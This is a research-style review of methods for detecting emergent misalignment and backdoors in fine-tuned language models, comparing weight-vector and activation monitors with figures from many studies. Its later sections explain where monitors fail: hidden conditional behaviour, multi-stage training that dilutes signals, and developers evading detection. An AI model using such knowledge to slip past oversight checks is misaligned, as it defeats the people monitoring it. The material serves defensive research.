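Schreiber and Goldstein's study suggests that there is often time to warn of emergent misalignment before it appears. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version was significantly worse than the secure one, which excludes the general damage that any fine-tuning can do. Each model had two runs with different seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one.

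For each misaligned run, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure and secure versions did not differ significantly:

| Model | Last safe step out of 40 | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 and 8 | 93% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 and 12 | 97% and 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |

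On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment became detectable, so a developer who stopped training at that point would keep most of the benefit. But each evaluation used only 720 completions, and could have missed a small amount of misalignment at a step judged safe. The fourth-power growth in Springer and colleagues' theory would produce this pattern, because the damage would rise smoothly but look sudden.

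On other data, misalignment emerges more gradually. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen models and Phi-4 mostly on bad advice. In most cases misalignment rose steadily as the training loss fell, with no long safe period. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on financial advice, and none clearly reduced misalignment while fitting the data equally well. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found that early stopping worked less well on medical data than on code, avoiding the broader effect of the medical data, untruthful answers, in 67% of cases.

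A cosine is hard to interpret when misalignment appears late in training. By step 8, DeepSeek has learned nearly everything it will learn about writing insecure code, but it still behaves well. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors turn quickly towards their final direction. If that holds here, the cosine with an evil vector may be almost the same at step 8 as at step 40, with the delta changing mainly in length. A high cosine at step 8 would then predict what will happen if training continues, but it would not show that the model is already misaligned. Nadaf's margin has a similar problem. On insecure code it rose by 37.4 in the first 20 steps and by only another 2.1 in the next 355, so it could hardly have shown when behaviour changed.

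### One rate can hide different behaviour

A monitor also needs a good definition of what it should predict. Most studies use a single misalignment rate, often measured with the eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single rate leaves out. Its benchmark, EMERGE, uses 3,202 test items to measure eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. It excludes items on the same subject as the training data.

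For each behaviour, they compare the rate before fine-tuning, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 60% to 70% is a shift of 0.25, because 10 points is a quarter of the 40 points left before 100%. The formula makes changes in common behaviours look larger than the raw difference. This matters for deception, which the original models already showed in 46% to 70% of cases.

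Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each. Rates on the eight questions tracked the overall amount of change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but were much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on the eight questions, the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what sampling error would produce. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuning on a set of misaligned maths answers also produced a rate of 0.00 but shifted deception by 0.31.

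If an evil vector flagged that insecure-code fine-tune, the alarm would count as false when judged by the eight questions, even though the model had become more discriminatory. A vector built from cruel and hateful answers might also fail to flag a fine-tune that mainly made the model deceptive. A team that cares about several of these behaviours probably needs a contrastive vector for each one, and labels that distinguish them.

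### The missing test

A convincing test of Fierro and Roger's proposal would fix every detail of the check before looking at any bad fine-tune. For each base model, the team would train opposing pairs for evil, deception and other behaviours, with several seeds, and average the resulting vectors. It would choose which matrices to compare, and then set a threshold using only harmless fine-tunes.

The fine-tunes to be checked should come from datasets that were not used to build the vectors. They should include code as well as advice, since the evidence for a shared direction is weakest between those two. Each bad dataset should have a harmless counterpart with the same requests but good answers, and all of these fine-tunes should use different seeds from the reference fine-tunes.

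EMERGE already describes most of the fine-tunes such a test would need. Twelve of its 13 datasets have a harmless counterpart, which makes 200 fine-tunes across the eight models. EMERGE uses only one seed for each, so a test with three seeds would require 400 more fine-tunes.

EMERGE also includes a useful hard case, Qwen3.8-27B, which was trained on the same bad data as the other models but had an average shift of only 0.001, compared with 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Domingues and colleagues suspect that LoRA reaches too little of the model's unusual architecture. If an evil vector flagged the Qwen fine-tunes anyway, it would be detecting bad training data rather than emergent misalignment. Some developers might still want to know about the data.

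The analysis should test two things. The first is whether a bad fine-tune scores higher than its harmless twin. A useless vector would score the bad one higher in at least 10 of 12 datasets only 2% of the time. Runs with different seeds on one dataset should not count as extra datasets, because they don't show that the check works on new kinds of data. The second, harder test is whether one threshold separates bad from harmless fine-tunes across all the datasets, because a monitor normally has no twin to compare with. Nadaf's first-step measure passed a version of the first test but failed the second.

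The team should save checkpoints throughout each run and measure all eight behaviours at each one to see whether the cosine crosses the threshold before behaviour changes, and by how many steps. It should also run simpler and rival checks on the same fine-tunes, including the length of the weight change, TRACE and an activation monitor like that of Nghiem and colleagues. If the length alone gave the same warning, there would be no need to build an evil vector.

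## Is it better to read the weights or the activations?

For detecting emergent misalignment, reading activations has worked better so far. In the one direct comparison, a monitor that read activations missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints, while the best monitor that read weights missed 17.1%. But the weight monitors measured only how much the weights had changed, not in which direction, so the comparison is weak evidence about contrastive weight vectors. Reading activations also requires choosing prompts, and the monitor can miss a change that affects the model's behaviour only on other prompts.

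### How a weight change becomes an activation change

Most of a model's weights sit in matrices that multiply an incoming activation a to give an output Wa. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW and the input stays the same, the output changes by

(W + ΔW)a − Wa = ΔWa

The effect therefore depends on the prompt. Xu and colleagues point out that activation steering, by contrast, adds the same vector for every input.

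Suppose one fine-tune adds 2 to the bottom-left entry of a 2 by 2 matrix, and another adds 2 to the bottom-right entry. The cosine between the two weight changes is 0. On a prompt that produces the input (1, 1), both fine-tunes raise the second output by 2. On a prompt that produces (1, −1), the bottom-left change still raises it by 2, but the bottom-right change lowers it by 2. Averaged over the two prompts, the bottom-right change seems to have no effect.

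Activation monitors usually do average over prompts, and then measure the shift along a direction d for some trait. If ā is the average input, the shift along d is

d · (ΔWā) = ΔW · (dāᵀ)

The right-hand side is the inner product of two matrices, so for a single layer, an activation monitor is a weight comparison with dāᵀ as the behaviour direction. The choice of prompts determines ā, and any part of ΔW that acts only on inputs perpendicular to ā does not affect the score.

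In a real model, fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, which shifts the input by Δa. The full change in the output is ΔWa + WΔa + ΔWΔa. An activation from a middle layer combines the effects of all the earlier weight changes, but it does not reflect changes in later layers. A weight comparison that handles each matrix separately leaves out the interactions between the changes.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out how far the two kinds of change are equivalent in a feed-forward block. Such a block turns an input h into W_d·m, where m is computed from h with two other matrices, W_g and W_u. For small changes, shifting the input by Δh or changing the weights alters the output by

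shifted input: W_d[p ⊙ (W_gΔh) + q ⊙ (W_uΔh)]

changed weights: W_d[p ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + q ⊙ (ΔW_u h)] + ΔW_d m

Here p and q are vectors that depend on h, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The formulas have the same form except for the last term, ΔW_d m. A shift in the block's output can supply that term, unlike a shift in its input.

The equivalence between changing weights and steering activations has limits, because a model adds each block's output F(x) to the block's input x. Suppose x is a single number and F(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Inputs of 1 and −1 then give 2 and −1. Doubling the weight on F changes these to 3 and −1. Steering that rescales the sum x + F(x) can't match both results, because turning 2 into 3 requires a factor of 1.5, which also turns −1 into −1.5.

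In practice these limits may not matter much. Adila and colleagues trained small, input-dependent activation shifts after every layer of four models. Average accuracy over six reasoning tests was within 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. They caution that the first-order argument may fail when the changes are large.

### A monitor built from seven traits

Nghiem and colleagues chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and paired each with 30 questions. They ran the original model on every pair and recorded one middle layer's activation at the end of each prompt. To get the trait direction, they subtracted the average activation for the discouraging prompts from the average for the encouraging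 ones and scaled the result to length 1.

The activation-based method tests a checkpoint by running it on 115 neutral prompts, such as questions about coping with a friend's betrayal or requests to explain a technical idea. It averages the activations and measures how far the average has moved along each of the seven directions since training began. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then predicts the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. A prediction above 6% triggers an alarm.

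The forest has to learn from labelled examples, which came from 12 calibration runs on each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The runs used three seeds for each of four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, maths problems, and a mostly harmless set with some harmful compliance. The 468 test checkpoints came from three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations.

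Each monitor in the next table used the same calibration and test runs. "Linear" means ridge regression, which predicts the rate from a weighted sum.

| What the monitor reads | Fitted with | Missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven trait directions | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| One "evil" activation direction | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
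| Length of the activation shift | Forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| LoRA update size in each layer | Linear | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| LoRA update size in each layer | Forest | 32.7% | 14.3% | 0.898 |
| LoRA update size as one number | Forest | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

A single number for the size of the update is a poor guide, presumably because the weights keep moving during training on any data. The size of the update in each layer is much better. With a linear fit, it was about as good as the seven trait directions and gave half as many false alarms. The activation monitor's lead therefore depends on the forest as well as on the activations. Tree-based methods had already done better than the linear one in cross-validation on the calibration runs, so the forest wasn't chosen after seeing the test results.

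Nghiem and colleagues did not compare any weight change with a behaviour direction by cosine or projection, but their activation results are a good reason to try it. Using the length of the activation shift missed 24.0% of dangerous checkpoints, and replacing it with the seven directions cut that to 1.8% without increasing false alarms. The directions had to be relevant, as using seven random directions missed 43.9% and using seven for traits such as humour and formality missed 36.9%. The equivalent test for weights would be to train an opposing pair for each of the seven traits and give the seven projections to the same forest.

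The length of the weight delta was also a weak signal in the backdoor study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. It was the least informative of five statistics on all three models, with average AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.61.

The headline figures for the activation monitor probably slightly overstate its performance, because two of the three test datasets contain bad advice and so does the calibration data. When Nghiem and colleagues removed all the advice from a larger calibration pool and tested on advice alone, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the data on reckless sports, it missed 68.0%, because the remaining calibration data included almost no dangerous checkpoints for three of the four models.

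The labels are also noisy. Each misalignment rate comes from at most 72 answers, so one more bad answer can change a checkpoint's label from safe (four bad answers, 5.6%) to dangerous (five, 6.9%).

### Harmful training or just training?

Two Llama fine-tunes show why several directions work better than one. A single axis accounts for 78.6% of the variance in drift across the seven traits, and both models had moved equally far along it. But their profiles across the seven traits differed, and so did their behaviour. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the model trained on misinformation.

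The matched sports data described earlier is the strictest test of this. On Llama and Qwen, even safe training moved the activations a long way, but the monitor predicted misalignment rates for the safe runs that were only 21% and 39% of those for the dangerous runs. Across all checkpoints, it missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. Four of these misses were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints. Every missed checkpoint had a true misalignment rate between 6% and 8.4%, close to the threshold. Nghiem and colleagues give no figures for update size on this control, where a measure of size would be most likely to fail.

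### An alarm at onset, not before it

Of the 36 test runs, 24 became dangerous. In four of those, the alarm came before misalignment passed 6%. In 16 it came at the same checkpoint, and in four it came later. It came 0.4 training steps early on average, with checkpoints ten steps apart. The monitor is therefore a low-compute substitute for repeated evaluation rather than a way to predict misalignment. It did best on Llama with financial advice, where the alarm came ten steps early on average. All five false alarms were in runs that later became dangerous.

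An alarm at onset is still useful if the developer has kept the previous checkpoint, because the models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study had usually learned most of the coding task by then.

### New training methods and new models

The activation monitor lost accuracy when Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on LoRA runs and applied it to full fine-tuning. It missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints, though it raised no false alarms and its AUROC was 0.931. Activations drift for about 60 steps under LoRA but reach their final level within ten steps under full fine-tuning, and the predicted rates were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but a team would need labelled full fine-tunes to find that threshold.

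The direction of the shift carried over much better than the threshold did. On the dangerous datasets, LoRA and full fine-tuning moved the seven trait scores in similar directions, with a cosine of at least 0.91. But Bao and colleagues' weight directions for the two methods were nearly perpendicular on three of four models. Both can be true because perpendicular weight changes can have the same effect on a given input, as in the 2 by 2 example. This pattern also fits Nadaf's finding that misaligned models share an activation shift and Paul's finding that weight and activation directions are nearly orthogonal.

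The 0.91 figure is less striking than it looks, though, because two random directions in seven dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.3, compared with almost zero in a space of millions of weights. On Llama and Gemma, even harmless maths training moved the scores in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice.

Unlike a contrastive weight vector, the seven trait scores can be used across model architectures, because each model has its own honesty direction. A forest calibrated on some models can therefore make predictions about another, but its accuracy varied. On Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, a forest calibrated on the four smaller models caught all 49 dangerous checkpoints with 7.4% false alarms. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints. Recalibrating on that model's own runs cut the misses to nine, with no false alarms.

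Smaller changes also require recalibration. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased the prompts that define the traits, misses rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Long harmless runs also drift far. An alarm that used only the main axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints in 626-step runs on ordinary instructions, and Nghiem and colleagues had to add the number of training steps as an input to fix this.

When the starting model was already misaligned, the monitor never raised an alarm, and recalibration didn't produce a good threshold. A weight delta has the same weakness, because it also contains only what has changed since fine-tuning began.

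### What each method costs

Most of the work in reading activations is calibration. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues needed 2,100 forward passes (runs of the model over a text without generating an answer) to find the trait directions. They then had to generate and grade about 11,000 answers, 72 for each of the 156 checkpoints from the 12 calibration runs. With the same effort, a team could directly evaluate every checkpoint of 12 new runs, so the monitor saves grading only if the team makes more than 12 further runs on the same model.

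| | Activation monitor | Contrastive weight vector |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights, and hardware that can run the model | Weights only, once the references exist |
| Setup for each base model | Trait prompts, 12 calibration runs, about 11,000 graded answers | Two fine-tunes per behaviour, up to 2,000 graded answers for their data, and harmless fine-tunes to set a threshold |
| Each new checkpoint | 115 forward passes | Inner products |
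| Result | A predicted misalignment rate | Movement towards a named behaviour |

The last row matters when comparing how much setup each method needs. A weight check that predicted a misalignment rate would also need labelled runs, and the monitors based on LoRA size used the same labelled runs as the activation monitor.

After setup, checking weights takes much less compute than checking activations. Lelle notes that a team can screen an adapter without a GPU and before the adapter has processed any input. This suits a public repository better than a single training run, because during training the developer already has the model loaded and 115 forward passes take little compute.

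Someone who can only prompt a model through a company's interface can use neither method. A weight check is also impossible if the publisher has merged an adapter into its base model and the original base is unavailable.

### What each can miss

The main weakness of reading activations is the reliance on neutral prompts, which may not trigger a conditional behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers to prompts with cues from the code. If such a model's activations also look normal on neutral prompts, an activation monitor would miss the misalignment. Nobody has tested whether they do, and Nghiem and colleagues make no claims about deliberately hidden backdoors. The weight delta contains the conditional change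 whatever the prompt, but detecting it still requires a direction that picks it out. Bao and colleagues' method, for instance, failed on backdoors.

Collecting more activations doesn't solve the problem if the relevant prompts are rare. *Watch the Weights* examines a model that complies with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Principal component analysis of its activations separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included only ten. A direction taken from the weight change separated them cleanly. The full method takes directions from the weight change and monitors activations along them. On five such models, it caught 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts, while measuring the size of the activation difference from a reference model caught between 11.5% and 97.4%.

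Activations have an advantage when nobody knows which behaviour to look for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of their originals on the first five tokens of random web text. The average difference, translated into words, often reveals the subject of the training. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". A GPT-5 agent with this information identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the model.

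Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed that signal, and most real fine-tunes use mixed data. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, mixing also kept the standard questions from revealing misalignment, so an evaluation and this way of reading activations could both miss the problem.

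## How would a team run this check, and what would it miss?

A team with access to the weights could run this check with a few dozen reference fine-tunes and one or two hundred harmless ones. The check would help the team choose which fine-tunes to evaluate first, but it couldn't show that a fine-tune is safe. None of the studies described so far ran a full trial with contrastive weight vectors, so the steps below combine what worked in separate experiments.

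### The procedure

1. Fix the base model and the training recipe. Keep the exact file of starting weights, and settle the training method, LoRA rank, matrices and number of steps, because changing any of these can shift the scores.
2. For each behaviour of concern, fine-tune opposing pairs with several seeds and average the resulting vectors. Check that adding the average to the model strengthens the behaviour without damaging arithmetic or changing other traits.
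3. Make a set of harmless fine-tunes with the same recipe. Include some that resemble bad ones, such as good medical advice and refusals of harmful requests.
4. Score the harmless fine-tunes at every checkpoint and against every direction. Set the threshold from the highest score in each run, then measure the false positive rate on new harmless fine-tunes.
5. Score each checkpoint of the fine-tune under inspection in the same way.
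6. Send flagged checkpoints to behavioural evaluation, and keep the earlier ones to fall back on.

For harmful compliance, Bao and colleagues' ratio is much better supported by evidence than a cosine, and a team can use the ratio in the same procedure.

How often the team saves checkpoints matters if it wants to stop a run in time. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on bad medical advice, 11 of them had their last checkpoint with acceptable alignment between steps 1 and 4, and the twelfth had none. A team that saved a checkpoint every ten steps would have had nothing safe to go back to except the starting model.

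A detector's false positive rate can more than triple depending on which harmless examples are used to test it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors meant to flag AI agents under an attacker's control. At the same threshold, one detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs but 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to be difficult.

Bulut is a good model for step 4. Before building the test set, Bulut fixed the threshold and set a limit of 9 alarms on 320 clean fine-tunes. Seven raised an alarm, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, and the true rate is below 4.07% with 95% confidence. If a check raises no alarms on n new harmless fine-tunes, its true false-alarm rate is below f with 95% confidence when (1 − f)ⁿ is at most 0.05. That takes 149 fine-tunes for f = 2% and 299 for f = 1%.

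The team has to repeat this work for each base model. At the same threshold, a simple script flagged 26 of Bulut's 320 clean fine-tunes of a model with 270 million parameters, but 17 of 27 clean fine-tunes of a version with a billion. The runs can take little compute on small models. Bulut made and tested 1,520 fine-tunes of the smaller model in 38.5 hours on one workstation.

### Who can run it

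A developer monitoring its own training run is best placed to do this check, because it has the starting weights, every checkpoint and the training recipe. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has them too, but its customers usually don't. Schreiber and Goldstein call access to checkpoints the critical missing feature of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and they ask providers to add automatic alignment monitoring during training. If customers could query the checkpoints but not see their weights, they could evaluate each checkpoint's behaviour, but only the provider could compare the weights.

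A platform that hosts open models has the weights but often doesn't know how the uploader trained them, so it would need separate thresholds for the common recipes and should expect more errors. Hurtado's check for removed refusals had a false positive rate of 11% on unfamiliar model families, but the test included only 37 harmless models, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. Hurtado recommends that a flag lead to a review rather than a rejection.

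### When bad fine-tunes are rare

As in the earlier example with 10,000 cases, suppose 1% of fine-tunes are bad, and the check catches 98% of them and flags 2% of the harmless ones. Only 98 of its 296 flags are right, or about one in three. In general, if a share p of fine-tunes is bad, the detection rate is t and the false positive rate is f, then

share of flags that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

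With t fixed at 98%, the formula gives:

| Share of fine-tunes that are bad | Flags that are right if f = 2% | Flags that are right if f = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 33% |

The 98% detection rate and 2% false positive rate are roughly those of Nghiem and colleagues' activation monitor, and nobody has shown that a contrastive weight vector can match them. Even for that monitor, the false positive rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 4.4%. If 1% of fine-tunes are bad, between 18% and 71% of flags would be right, depending on where in that interval the true rate falls.

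A detector with a high AUROC can still raise more false alerts than true ones when real cases are rare. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* had an AUROC of 0.879 but raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), language models judge whether other models' answers contain hidden intentions, and the share of flags that are correct falls sharply when hidden intentions are present in only 5% of cases.

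False alarms are much easier to tolerate if a flag only triggers an evaluation. In the example with 10,000 fine-tunes, the team would evaluate 296 instead of all of them and miss two bad ones. If it rejected every flagged fine-tune without looking further, it would wrongly reject 198 developers' work.

### Many checkpoints and many directions

A false positive rate of 2% per score becomes much higher when a team looks at many scores. If errors were independent, a harmless run with 13 checkpoints would raise at least one false alarm with probability

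1 − 0.98¹³ ≈ 23%

If 1% of runs were bad, only about 4% of the flagged runs would be bad. Checking seven behaviour directions would raise the number of scores per run to 91 and the chance of a false alarm to 84%.

Real errors aren't independent, because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their weight changes. With one direction, the false-alarm rate per run should therefore be between 2% and 23%. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor raised no false alarms in the 12 runs that stayed safe throughout, but with so few runs, a true rate as high as 22% per run could still produce that result.

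Setting the threshold from each harmless run's highest z-score, as in step 4, deals with this. A team that flags only runs scoring above all of its 49 harmless ones will have a false positive rate of 2% per run, however many checkpoints and directions it uses. But using more checkpoints and directions raises the threshold, so the check will miss more of the weaker cases. It therefore makes sense to build directions only for behaviours that the team would act on.

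### After a flag

A team needs another kind of evidence to identify a false alarm, because rerunning the check on the same weights gives the same cosine. Even Bulut's language-model reader, whose output could have varied, gave the same verdict on all 31 pages it read twice. When Bulut changed the description of what the fine-tune was supposed to do, five of seven falsely flagged models were flagged again.

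Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an agent that a company selling fine-tuning could use for a thorough follow-up. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, can read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a set of harmful requests. It then gives a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight harmful fine-tunes, chosen because each training example looked innocent by itself, and five harmless ones, auditing each one 20 times.

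| What the agent could use | Harmful fine-tunes detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All its tools | 56.2% |

An evaluator should see the training data whenever possible, because it helps in choosing what to ask. The 1% false positive rate is uncertain because the 100 audits behind it covered only five harmless models. Some of those models had accidentally become slightly less safe, so a few of the alarms counted as false may have been useful warnings.

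If the weight check and the agent made independent errors, 55 of the 98 bad fine-tunes flagged in the earlier example would fail the audit, along with 2 of the 198 harmless ones. Nearly all the fine-tunes that failed both checks would be bad, but 45 of the original 100 bad ones would have passed one check or the other. So passing the audit shouldn't automatically cancel a high weight score. A team could hold those cases for human review, particularly if the fine-tune will have access to anything sensitive.

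### Behaviour can return by another route

The check relies on the assumption that a change in behaviour moves the weights along the known direction. The refusal experiment by Glass and colleagues shows how that assumption can fail.

They started by finding a direction d in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and controls refusal. They then changed the matrices that write to the residual stream:

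W′ = W − a·ddᵀW

With a = 1, the matrix's output has no component along d. They applied this full edit to three Llama models, and weaker edits, with a strength set for each layer, to Qwen and SOLAR. They then trained every weight of the edited models with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a second model rates highly. The supervised fine-tuning used about 262,000 instruction examples, of which roughly one in a thousand was a refusal.

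| Share of harmful requests refused | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

On average, supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the edit's effect on refusal, while RLHF removed 2%. The two methods used different data and settings, so the gap doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally removes less of an edit's effect.

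To see whether training had undone the edit, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited matrices write along d:

recovery = (|dᵀW_after| − |dᵀW_edited|) / (|dᵀW_original| − |dᵀW_edited|)

A recovery of 0 means the edit is intact, and 1 means the original strength is back. Across 20 runs, including some with an edit for shorter answers, the mean recovery was 0.004. It was only 0.010 in the runs where refusal returned. Recovery in the weights did not correlate significantly with recovery in behaviour.

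This can happen in a toy model that refuses whenever its two weights add up to at least 1. Its weights start at (1, 0). The edit changes them to (0, 0), so the model stops refusing. Further training changes them to (0, 1), and the model refuses again. The first weight, the only one the edit changed, is still 0, so a monitor that measures movement back along the edit would detect none.

The real models moved along d, on average 2.9 times as far as along a random direction. But on the fully edited Llama models, that movement had a cosine of only 0.071 with the pattern that the edit had removed. If the original weights write about as strongly along d as along other directions, these figures imply a cosine of roughly 0.003 between the whole update and a reversal of the edit. That is well above chance but about what Altaf found between unrelated harmless fine-tunes, so no threshold could reliably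 distinguish the reversal from harmless fine-tuning.

A contrastive vector built by training might still do better, because Glass and colleagues measured only the matrices they had edited and didn't identify which changes restored refusal. A team can test its own vector by removing a behaviour, restoring it with several kinds of training, and checking whether the vector detects its return each time.

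### Other blind spots

A sycophancy vector can't detect a behaviour that moves the weights in some other direction. Adding vectors helps only with behaviours that someone has thought of and can produce examples of. For example, Bao and colleagues' method did worse than chance at ranking backdoored models until they added backdoored references.

Model diffing instead starts from what the fine-tune changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates the main directions of a weight change into words. A variant searches for a backdoor's trigger by ranking every token by how closely its internal representation matches the inputs the fine-tune taught the model to respond to. The paper's score is meant to compare methods, not to flag fine-tunes, so a person or another model still has to judge whether the words look suspicious. Model diffing is a useful addition when a fine-tune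 has a large weight change but scores low on every named behaviour.

With the wrong base model, the delta includes changes unrelated to the fine-tune, though the check can sometimes still work. Hurtado took a Qwen3 chat model whose refusals had been removed and compared it with the pretrained model instead of the original chat model. The weight signal fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to detect the edit. But that signal measures how much of the change lies in a single direction, and removing refusals produces an unusually concentrated change. A cosine for a diffuse behaviour such as sycophancy would probably be affected more, because the delta would also include all the chat training. Comparing raw weights can catch a gross mismatch. For an upload from a stranger, Hurtado recommends a base model whose publisher has signed its hash, a short code computed from a file that changes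 if anyone alters the file.

These checks can't yet be relied on for reinforcement learning, mainly because nobody has tested them on it properly, and a classifier calibrated on one training method can fail completely on another. Reinforcement learning can also produce smaller weight changes. In Glass and colleagues' refusal experiments, RLHF moved the weights along d by 0.7% of their original strength in that direction, compared with 2.1% for supervised fine-tuning. A team that uses reinforcement learning should also use it to make both its behaviour pairs and its harmless runs.

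Training in several stages can make a behaviour-related change harder to detect. Suppose the first stage produces a weight change of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.3 with a behaviour direction, and the second adds a change of length 3 that is perpendicular to both the first change and the behaviour direction. The cosine for the total change is then 0.3/√10, or about 0.09. A developer who kept the weights between stages can score each stage's change separately, but an outsider with only the final model can't.

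Developers who deliberately try to avoid detection may succeed, so the check is better suited to accidents and careless training than to determined attackers.

### What a low score is worth

A team can measure the check's detection rate only on the kinds of bad fine-tune it has thought to make, so a low score may be less reassuring than it looks. In the example with 10,000 fine-tunes, 9,704 pass and only 2 of those are bad, so passing lowers the probability that a fine-tune is bad from 1% to 0.02%. That figure assumes the check catches 98% of all bad fine-tunes, including kinds the team never tested.

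Suppose half of the 100 bad fine-tunes are of unfamiliar kinds, which the check flags no more often than harmless ones. It then catches 49 of the 50 familiar ones and 1 of the 50 unfamiliar ones, so 50 bad fine-tunes pass. Passing the check therefore only halves the probability that a fine-tune is bad, from 1% to 0.5%. A low score provides no evidence about whether a fine-tune has a particular unfamiliar behaviour.

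A team can estimate how many bad fine-tunes the check misses by evaluating a random sample of those that pass. If it evaluates 299 and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passing fine-tunes are bad in ways its evaluation can detect. A sample of that size is far too small to show that the figure is as low as 0.02%.
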